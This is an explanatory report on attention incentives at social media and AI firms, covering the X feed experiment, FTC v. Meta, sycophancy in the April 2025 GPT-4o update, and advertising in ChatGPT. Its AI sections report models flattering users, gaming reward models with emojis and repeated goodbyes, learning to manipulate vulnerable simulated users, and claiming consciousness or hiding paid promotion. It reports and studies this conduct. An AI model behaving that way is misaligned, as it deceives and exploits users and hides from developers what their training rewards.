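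Influence over opinion is harder to measure because people choose what they read, so the experiment on X assigned feeds at random. In July 2023 the researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to keep to either the ranked or the chronological feed. After an average of seven weeks, 4,965 people completed a second survey. About three-quarters had used the ranked feed before the experiment and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of both starting and stopping use of the ranked feed.

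The table gives the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched and similar people who stayed where they were.

| Outcome | Ranked feed switched on | Ranked feed switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Viewed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, unfavourably | +7.4 | −0.8 |
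| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the ranked feed on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. Across all the questions on policy and current events combined, switching the ranked feed on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a small effect by the usual rule of thumb. The true figure could plausibly be from 0.04 to 0.21. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the change, and Democrats hardly moved.

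Neither switch significantly affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues change more easily than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the ranked feed was on. It showed them conservative activists, and some users followed those accounts. Because follows persist, the accounts' posts would keep appearing in a chronological feed too. When the researchers checked, the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

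This also explains how the result can be consistent with the 2020 study on Meta's platforms, which Guess and colleagues published in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* Moving people to a chronological feed did not detectably change their attitudes, even though they used the services less and saw noticeably different political content. But that study only switched the ranking off, for people who had already used it for years, and switching it off had no detectable effect on attitudes in the X experiment either. Removing the ranking is a poor way to test whether it had already changed people's attitudes, because those changes could persist without it.

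Other explanations are possible. People using the chronological feed on X had deliberately turned off the default, and they may respond differently to new material than people who kept it. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not change the result, but the researchers could not adjust for personality. X is also more political than Facebook or Instagram. To settle the matter, someone would have to switch on a ranked feed for Facebook users who had never had one, and few such people exist.

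Studies in which people left Facebook altogether fit the explanation, since leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. A similar experiment in 2020 reduced reported support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

The experiment on X is good evidence that a ranking system can change political opinions, but it does not show that anyone at X wanted this change. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. An owner who wanted to change opinions could adjust the ranking, but nobody has shown how much opinions would change, or whether users would notice and leave.

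### How Facebook's users lost their vote

For a few years Facebook offered its users a formal say in its policies. In February 2009, after a backlash against new terms of use that seemed to give the company permanent rights over people's posts, Zuckerberg promised that users would help govern the site. If a proposed policy change drew more than 7,000 comments, Facebook would hold a vote. The result would be binding if at least 30% of active users voted, and advisory otherwise.

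None of Facebook's user votes came close to the turnout needed to bind the company. About 666,000 people voted in April 2009, when Facebook had some 200 million users, and about 343,000 voted in June 2012. Later that year Facebook proposed to abolish the votes, in a package that also let it share data with Instagram, which it had just bought. Nearly 669,000 people voted on the package and 88% of them opposed it, but the result wasn't binding and Facebook adopted the changes. With a billion users, a binding result needed about 300 million votes, more than twice as many as Americans had just cast in their presidential election.

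Turnout may have been low simply because most people did not care about the wording of a privacy policy. But the threshold also rose with every new user, so the system became harder to use as the company it was meant to restrain grew. Facebook went on to reach more than three billion people a month. Its growth after 2012 suggests either that few users valued the vote enough to leave over it or that leaving had become too difficult, but these figures don't show which.

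### The case that Meta has no monopoly

The ruling in *FTC v. Meta* is the strongest evidence against premise 2. In American law, a company has monopoly power if it can profitably charge much more than competition would allow. Facebook and Instagram are free, so Boasberg asked whether Meta could profitably make them significantly worse, for instance by filling them with ads. That depends on where users would go instead. The FTC argued that only Snapchat and a small network called MeWe also offered a place to keep up with friends and family.

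Boasberg relied mainly on what people did when an app became unavailable. Nine months after India banned TikTok in 2020, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook. Facebook use had not changed in a comparison group of other countries, weighted to match India's earlier habits. Time on Instagram rose by 150% in India and by about 25% in the comparison group. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans used Instagram 58% or 72% more, depending on the measure. When Meta's apps failed for several hours in October 2021, TikTok gained the most extra time, followed by YouTube.

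Boasberg concluded that all these apps compete in one market, in which Meta has around 30% of the time people spend. Without YouTube, Meta's share would be 54%, still well below 75%, the lowest share at which the Supreme Court has ever found monopoly power. Meta's share was also falling. Young adults had cut their time on Facebook by a quarter as TikTok spread among them, so having their attention in 2018 did not ensure that Meta would keep it.

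His decision depends partly on timing, because Boasberg held that the FTC had to prove a monopoly at the time of the trial. He allowed that the FTC's narrower market might have existed in 2020, or when Facebook bought Instagram in 2012. The FTC maintains that Meta has held an illegal monopoly for more than a decade, and it announced an appeal on 20 January 2026 (Bloomberg, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). It argues that the judge should have considered the market at the time the FTC sued (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). More than two dozen state attorneys general support the appeal (Law360, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). Meta answered in August by pointing again to how few posts from friends its users now see (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). The FTC was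 still pressing the appeals court to revive the case in October (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

Even if the ruling stands, it doesn't settle the capture argument, because several companies can hold concentrated power without any one of them being a monopoly. When TikTok went offline, its users mostly went to Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, which shows that these services compete but also that there are few large alternatives. They all use software to choose videos by predicting what each user will watch.

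Competition also pushed Meta further towards holding attention. Users told Meta in surveys that they wanted more posts from friends, and the FTC took the shortage of such posts as a sign that Meta could safely ignore them. Boasberg disagreed, because friends were posting less and users' behaviour contradicted the surveys. When Facebook raised or lowered friends' content by 20%, the time people spent there hardly changed, whereas Reels increased time on Instagram by almost half. He concluded that Meta was giving its customers what they wanted. Such revealed preferences are a reasonable way to decide whether products compete, but the collective-trap experiments suggest that many people spend time on services they would rather did not exist.

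Premise 2 therefore holds better for the industry than for any company in it. Company records and controlled experiments firmly support the steps from attention to revenue and data, and from money to better ranking. One good experiment on one platform supports the step from ranking to political opinion. The claim that users cannot leave a particular company is weaker than it was ten years ago, at least outside messaging. The idea that owners can steer opinion wherever they like is still an inference.

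### Juries and addictive design

Competition law is little help to someone who objects that every large service uses the same methods. Lawsuits over product design suit that complaint better, because a company can be liable for a harmful design even if its competitors have copied it.

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that campaigners welcomed both this verdict and another in New Mexico the day before. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles jury decided Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. This also supports premise 1, although a jury's finding about one plaintiff does not measure how the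 design affects users in general.

The judge refused to overturn the award of $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July. Meta took in that much from advertising about every twenty minutes in 2024. One such verdict will not change how a feed works, though thousands of them might.

Several states have brought a much larger case, claiming that Meta intentionally made its products addictive. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss most of the case and scheduled a trial for August 2026 before an advisory jury, whose verdict does not bind the judge, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. As the trial approached, Law360's *Stakes Are High In Meta Bellwether Social Media Trial* reported that the potential liability was as high as a trillion dollars and that one legal expert called the fight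 "existential" for the industry.

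## Whether AI assistants are trained to hold attention

An AI assistant has no feed to rank, but its developer influences the answers people get by training the model and choosing which version to release. Under premise 3, AI firms have the same incentive to hold attention as social media companies do. If they act on it, users' approval and return visits should affect the training, the choice of version, or both.

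### How reward signals shape an assistant

In its first stage of training, a language model learns only to continue text. Developers then train it on example answers from people or other models, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, software rates them, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, which separately measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety or popularity with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the choice of signals and their weights shape how the model behaves.

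People cannot rate millions of answers by hand, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings people would give. In simplified form, the total for each answer is

reward = (weight of usefulness × predicted usefulness) + (weight of approval × predicted approval) + … and so on for every signal

A user might ask whether her first novel is ready for publishers when it isn't. Using invented scores, suppose a candid answer rates 0.8 for usefulness and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one rates 0.6 and 0.9. If usefulness has a weight of 1 and approval a weight of 0.3, the candid answer scores higher, 0.92 to 0.87. If the developer lowers the weight of usefulness to 0.7, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68, even if nobody wanted flattery. These weights change what the model writes in later conversations, whereas the weights in a feed only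 reorder posts that people have already written.

### Training on users' reactions

Meta's researchers have published a clear example of user approval being used as a training reward. Users of the Meta AI assistant can respond to a reply with a heart, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave them to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to use the assistant in their second week. Predicted approval was therefore also meant as a rough proxy for whether people would return.

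They then trained three versions of the same model, varying only the weight on predicted hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
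| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful but did not get longer, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so it could not correct a model that pleased people with false answers.

But the two versions trained on hearts asked only about half as many follow-up questions as the first version, and the one that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who weren't leaving. People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, so the model had learned to try to end conversations itself. Approval and time spent can evidently conflict, so a company that trains a model to win approval isn't necessarily training it to keep users talking longer.

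Another team at Meta did train for engagement and described it as the goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted people to use the characters more regularly ("breadth") and more each week ("depth"). Trained annotators ranked possible replies by how engaging they were, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings, then used it to train the chat model. The team then ran a seven-day A/B test, giving different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing what they did.

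After the public launch in July 2024, seven of the eight new versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception was version 12, which reduced depth by 2.9% even though the reward model rated its replies higher than its predecessor's about 71% of the time, well above the usual range. The chat model had learned to write replies that scored well with the reward model instead of replies that engaged users, and had started to overuse emojis.

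The team also predicted whether a user would send another message within ten minutes. They used this prediction to help select example replies for training, but not as a direct reward, because a model could too easily learn to exploit it. They had similar doubts about the thumbs-up button, since people tend to press it at the end of a chat, when flattery is common.

This is the most direct evidence that a company can optimise conversation for engagement and that doing so works, at least over a week. It is weaker evidence about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because Nie and colleagues contrast their characters with ordinary assistants, which are mostly meant to be knowledgeable and truthful. Specialisation also made their model worse at difficult mathematics, with an early version scoring 50.5% on a test, compared with 68% for the model it came from.

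### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a general assistant began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Within days, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and it explained how in a longer account on 2 May.

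The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The candid answer about the novel fared worse in the same way when usefulness was given less weight. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought it had probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and nobody outside the company has been able to repeat the training with and without the new signal.

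In the review required before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it, judging by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

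User approval therefore influenced the product twice. It affected what the model learned, and later it was one reason managers overruled the people whose job was to notice this sort of fault. The second influence matters more for premise 3, because it would remain even if a company removed all user feedback from the reward. A firm that trains ten versions and keeps the one people return to most is selecting for return visits, whatever it trained each version to do.

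Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that users in the A/B test preferred the update, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Three said that before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy. These employees were anonymous. In its own accounts, OpenAI confirms the favourable A/B tests and the testers' unease but does not mention daily return rates.

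Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters on the record that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, and that this was controversial inside the company. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said that the company looks at how many people return, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. OpenAI therefore confirms that it tracks return visits, and according to well-sourced reporting, those visits helped decide this particular release. There is no public evidence that OpenAI ever rewarded the model for return visits during training.

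Wong's explanation is reasonable, since people do come back to useful things. But return visits don't distinguish people who wanted help from people who wanted praise. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is similarly ambiguous because a company could measure it by asking people months later whether the assistant had helped them or by counting how many still used it.

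Restoring a version from late March did not remove the problem either. Altman had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates, including that one, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a proposal that would have reduced use. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though distress may have led some of them to use it more. Safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the reporters say the idea lapsed for months, until evidence emerged of severe effects on some users.

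A/B tests are poor at detecting this kind of harm because a few badly affected people hardly change an average. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Simulated users are simpler than people, so the experiment shows that training on feedback can produce this behaviour, but not that it did in ChatGPT.

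### What came before the longest conversations

Transcripts are another kind of evidence, because they show what an assistant said before people kept talking. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages in logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of the logs came through a support group, and most of the messages were from conversations with GPT-4o. Some users believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel or awakened a conscious machine, and one died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

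The researchers used a language model to label every message with whichever of 28 categories applied, then estimated how much longer the conversation continued after each type. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot claimed to be conscious, misrepresented its abilities or told users that their ideas had grand significance. Messages of this last kind made up 37.5% of the chatbots' messages.

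The method can't establish whether declarations of love kept people talking. The researchers adjusted for how far through a conversation each message came. A message halfway through a conversation of 400 messages has 200 still to follow, and one halfway through a conversation of 20 has ten. The result therefore largely reflects a comparison of long conversations with short ones, with more romance in the long ones. People may talk for longer because the chatbot says it loves them, or love may come up because they have been talking for hours. Users often seem to have raised the subject first. Once a user had expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to express it within its next few messages.

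Every participant had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the study has no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot just as much without being harmed. In a check, the study's labels matched the majority of human raters about 78% of the time. Moore and colleagues present their results as correlations and call for research that could establish causes.

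Even a proven effect on conversation length would not show what a developer intended. Language models learn from human writing, including love stories and science fiction about machines that become conscious, and a model could continue such a story without having been rewarded for keeping users talking. Still, some users in the logs encountered the behaviour one would expect from a product designed to hold their attention, whatever the companies meant to optimise.

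### Warmth, deference and getting work done

There is a good case that much of what looks like an attempt to hold attention is good manners. Psychologists call it "conversational receptiveness" when someone engages thoughtfully with another person's view while remaining willing to disagree. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people value this when the verdict is unfavorable. They selected replies from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, using only replies that said the poster was. A language model rewrote each reply to be more receptive without changing the verdict, and 200 participants compared the two versions.

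Participants rated the gentler versions of human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to them. The preference was just as strong among participants who agreed that the person was in the wrong, so sympathy with the person's side does not explain it. Gentler versions of model-written replies scored only 0.13 points higher than the originals, probably because the originals were already fairly receptive.

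Common tests of sycophancy penalize validation and positive language, and the gentler replies scored as more sycophantic although they delivered the same criticism. Some of the alarming figures about chatbot flattery may therefore partly reflect tact. If a company trained its assistant to be tactful, users would probably come back more often, and they would have no reason to complain.

In practice, warmth and deference are hard to separate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) found in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* that training for warmth raised error rates by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by about 11 points when the user had stated a false belief. Developers may therefore make an assistant less truthful when they only mean to make it friendlier.

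A second defence is that sycophancy may come mostly from training that happens before models learn from people's preferences. The usual explanation is that people like to be agreed with, so training on their preferences rewards agreement. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimising models for users' well-being, treats sycophancy as a predictable result of this training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the behaviour had come from the first stage of training and from training on example answers.

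This result weakens the idea that sycophancy must be a sign of engagement optimisation. Developers are still responsible, since they choose the example answers. The result is also consistent with OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update, because the three models learned from fixed collections of preferred and rejected answers, not from the live reactions of millions of people. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones. Frontier models had written many of the example answers, so the small models may have picked up sycophancy that preference training had produced in the frontier models.

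The third defence is that people use assistants to get things done. A programmer wants code that runs, and an AI company can reward a model for passing an automatic check without asking whether anyone enjoyed the reply. A customer who pays a monthly fee has good reason to prefer an assistant that finishes in one exchange to one that needs five. Assistants do differ from social media feeds in this respect, because a feed has no task to complete.

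But rewarding correct answers does not reliably make a model less deferential. In one of the three models that Yang and colleagues tested, the largest increase in agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came during a final stage that rewarded answers a computer could verify. People also use assistants for more than work. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used interviews and diaries to follow 18 people in the United States who relied on chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with tasks such as planning or coursework and drifted into personal matters, often without noticing. They described comfort, especially when they could not afford therapy, but also dependence and one-sided validation. Despite its title, the study has no evidence about how companies trained the chatbots, but it does suggest that a company can't treat work and companionship as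 separate markets with separate risks.

### Sycophancy in later models

In response to the episode, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block a launch over a model's behaviour even if A/B tests looked good. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and challenged delusional thinking more, which counts against the simplest version of premise 3.

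Some users complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had already decided to let customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, including a "friendly" one. Even if no one instructs engineers to make a model flatter people, a target for daily users makes it harder for a company to release one that flatters them less.

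Measurements from 2026 suggest that the leading companies have nonetheless made progress on one form of deference. Isley and colleagues gave models the same quarrel twice, once as the user's own story and once as a neutral third-person account, and checked whether the model blamed the user less in the first case. A score of 0.5 means the framing made no difference overall, and a higher score means the model favoured the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, while Meta's older open-weight model Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. The test covers only moral advice and one way of influencing a model, so these models could still give in to a user who insists on a wrong answer in mathematics or medicine.

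A simple instruction was also enough to change the result. When the researchers told Claude and Gemini to be more receptive, the models' scores rose to 0.56 and 0.54, which means they had started to side with the user. The scores stayed at 0.50 or below when each model reached its verdict before rewriting the answer in a kinder tone. A "friendly" setting could have the same side effect as the instruction, and a company that judged the setting by return visits might never notice.

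## Advertising as the price of free access

How much a company gains from holding people's attention depends on how it earns its money. In 2026 OpenAI began putting advertisements in ChatGPT, adopting the business model that supports social media. It argued, in line with the broad-access scenario, that advertising would keep a capable assistant free or cheap for people who would not otherwise pay for one. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, offered a cynic's version, in which the company expands usage, makes money from it, and calls the result "access".

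In 2024 Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. By October 2025 he was saying that he actively liked Instagram's advertisements, the company blog Growl reported. The NYU center links OpenAI's change of course to internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026.

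### From a test to a global business

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear below answers for logged-in adults who use the free version or the $8-a-month Go subscription. Plus, at $20 a month, Pro, at $200, and the business versions have no advertisements, as Goldman reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026). Free and Go users make up the great majority of ChatGPT's billion weekly users, according to Yang (2026) of the Chinese news site DoNews. Free users can turn advertisements off in exchange for fewer free messages a day, as OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains. People who want to avoid advertisements therefore have to pay for a version without them or accept less use of the free one.

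By 11 August OpenAI had launched ChatGPT advertisements in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. On 31 August, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that advertising had reached an annualised run rate of $1 billion. A run rate is recent income scaled up to a full year, so OpenAI had not yet received that much. By 24 September the advertisements had expanded to 63 countries, according to Rijo's *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (2026).

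In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put the annualized run rate for ChatGPT ads at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online sales day on 30 November. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) notes that retailers spend heavily around that day, so the higher rate may not last.

### How the system chooses an advertisement

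In the February test, OpenAI matched advertisements to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and how the user had responded to earlier advertisements. Advertisers describe the context they want in up to 280 characters of ordinary language, according to *LLM Ads Explained* (2026). They don't bid on keywords as they do in a search engine. Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that by October a custom language model was interpreting what a user wanted over several turns of conversation and running the auction. Businesses can buy advertisements directly or through agencies, but only OpenAI's system decides which ones appear.

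According to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*, OpenAI has also tested placements that hold several advertisers, and it sells these placements by second-price auction. The highest bidder in such an auction wins but pays a price set by the next-highest bid.

The bids themselves have changed too. By the end of August, most campaigns used either payment per click or "outcome-optimized" bidding, in which the system looks for users likely to do what the advertiser wants, such as buy something. OpenAI's help page describes selection by "expected relevance and outcomes". In a typical auction of this kind, software estimates what each advertisement is worth before showing it:

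expected value = value of the event to the advertiser × probability of the event

Here is an invented example with two advertisers, who each value a click at $1 or a purchase at $40.

| Advertisement | Chance of a click | Chance that a clicker buys | Value when bidding for clicks | Value when bidding for purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers with a striking picture | 4% | 1% | 4 cents | 1.6 cents |
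| Shoes for runners with sore knees | 2% | 5% | 2 cents | 4 cents |

The trainers win the auction if advertisers bid for clicks, but the specialist shoes win if they bid for purchases. Bidding for purchases therefore rewards the company for knowing who is about to buy what. A user who explains that her knee hurts, she has a race in six weeks and she can spend $120 tells the system far more than someone who types "running shoes" into a search engine.

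A company that runs a feed earns more when people stay longer, whereas one whose assistant earns money from purchases could make more from a ten-minute conversation about shoes than from an idle hour. The user might be glad of the advice, but the company then has a financial interest in what she decides and a reason to learn as much as it can about her plans. The company also still benefits from more visits, because each one is another chance to sell something.

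To learn whether a purchase followed an advertisement, OpenAI needs information from shops. It offers them Pixel, a piece of tracking code for their websites, and a Conversions API, which lets their computers report sales directly. Buchodi, in *Technical breakdown of OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising platform and attribution system*, captured some of this traffic from the phones of people who had consented. Each advertisement carried four encrypted tokens that linked a click in ChatGPT to what the visitor did next, and a tool on the merchant's site reported product views to OpenAI. According to OpenAI, advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks, but this does not limit what OpenAI itself can learn from the data they send.

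### Which promises outsiders can check

OpenAI attached a set of promises to its advertising. Some are easy to verify, and others depend on decisions inside the company.

| Promise | Whether outsiders can check it |
|---|---|
| Plus, Pro and business accounts carry no advertisements | Yes, by using one |
| Advertisements carry a label and stay separate from answers | Yes, on the screen and in the data that reaches the browser |
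| None appear to under-18s, or near topics such as health and politics | Partly, with test accounts, though OpenAI itself predicts some users' ages |
| Advertisers never see conversations, and OpenAI never sells them users' data | Partly, because advertisers know what they receive |
| Users control personalisation and can delete their advertising data | Partly, because they can see the settings but not what happens on OpenAI's computers |
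| Advertisements do not influence answers | Only crude violations |
| OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT | No |

An outside analysis summarised by AI Beat (2026) found that advertisements reach the user as objects separate from the answer, within the same stream of data. But the analysis can't show what influenced the wording of the answer before it was sent. The NYU center says users can't tell either, because they have no access to the training data or the later adjustments to the model. Researchers could compare the answers that free and paying users get, or answers in countries with and without advertising. These comparisons would reveal a system that added favourable remarks about advertisers for free users only, but they would miss a preference that training had built into the model everyone uses.

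The promise about time spent dates from January, when OpenAI stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" (quoted in Reece, 2026). An Advisor Perspectives (2026) commentary judged this pledge harder to keep than the others. Neither the February announcement nor the August one repeats it, although that doesn't mean OpenAI has dropped it. Outside estimates are consistent with the pledge. Average daily time per user fell from 25.2 minutes in early March to 20.6 in mid-May, according to Apptopia figures in Digiday's *Why OpenAI’s ad business is still a work in progress*. But usage can fall for many reasons, and it could have fallen even if OpenAI was trying to raise it.

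A company could also keep the exact terms of this promise and still pursue attention in another form. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about how much time people spend than about whether they did what they came for, but that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

### Advertisements inside the answer

The most important promise is that advertisers can't influence what ChatGPT tells people. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) at the University of Michigan tested what might happen without that promise. They built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and recruited 179 people in the United States, who thought the study was about the chatbot's personality. The participants used it for about half an hour for tasks such as writing stories, planning meals and drafting cover letters.

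A language model identified the topic of each request and inferred a profile of the user. The system then picked one of ten products associated with that topic and instructed the chatbot to work it into the answer. About a third of participants got no advertisements, a third got unlabelled ones, and a third got advertisements disclosed by a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer. Half of each group used GPT-3.5 and half used GPT-4o, a stronger model.

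Between 67% and 88% of participants shown advertisements, depending on the group, noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Among people using GPT-4o, those shown unlabelled advertisements rated the chatbot as more helpful and more credible than those shown none. Some participants mistook the product links for references. About half of those shown a "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and only four clicked on it. One person asked the chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and it said no. Another found the design software Canva promoted in a cover letter. When the researchers later raised the subject of advertising, many participants called the practice manipulative or intrusive.

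Each of the six groups had only about 30 people, and the researchers did not measure what anyone bought. The chatbot also advertised in every answer where the product was remotely relevant, which a company would probably avoid. A later article, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026), emphasises that many participants felt the AI had affected their decisions. But some of those who planned to follow its suggestions had seen no advertisements, and people generally consult a chatbot because they want it to affect their decisions.

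ChatGPT shows advertisements as labelled cards below the answer, so these results don't describe how it works now. But the results suggest that users would be poor at noticing if OpenAI broke its promise, and might even prefer the answers they got. OpenAI reported in March that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That is reassuring about labelled cards, but the Michigan chatbot might have scored just as well on similar measures before anyone mentioned advertising.

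Removing the separation could also be profitable. Researchers at business schools in Frankfurt and Vienna compared visits to online shops from different sources. *ChatGPT's paid traffic is worth far less than Google's* (von Hoffman, 2026) reports that, before ChatGPT carried advertisements, 2.21% of visits from its unpaid recommendations led to a purchase. For visits from its advertisements, the figure was 0.37%. People who follow a recommendation may already be closer to buying, so a paid recommendation would not necessarily do six times as well as a separate advertisement. But anyone at OpenAI who needed to raise advertising revenue would notice the difference.

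### Hitzig's argument

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the week the test began, after two years as a researcher helping to shape how the company built and priced its models. She explained why in an essay for The New York Times, which DT Next reprinted. She does not think advertising is immoral, and she accepts that AI is expensive to run.

For years, she argues, people have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and beliefs about God, partly because they thought it had no ulterior agenda. She calls the result an archive of human candour that has no precedent, and says advertising based on it could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand. "No precedent" may be too strong, since search engines also have records of people's private worries, though people rarely explain themselves to a search engine. The Michigan chatbot inferred one participant's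 age range, gender, occupation, interests and personality traits from a single session, and OpenAI has years of conversations to draw on.

She then argues that commercial incentives will weaken the rules. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later ones would not, and cited Facebook, which stopped letting users vote on its policies. Ten months later, the labels and the separation are still in place. OpenAI has made changes in areas its promises don't cover, such as outcome-based bidding, tracking on merchants' sites and custom audiences, which let advertisers target defined groups of people. It also plans to let businesses interact with users in "more native ways". Simo suggested in January that people might soon be able to ask an advertisement questions. An advertiser would then pay for a conversation in the same window where people get independent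 advice, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that its own answers were unaffected.

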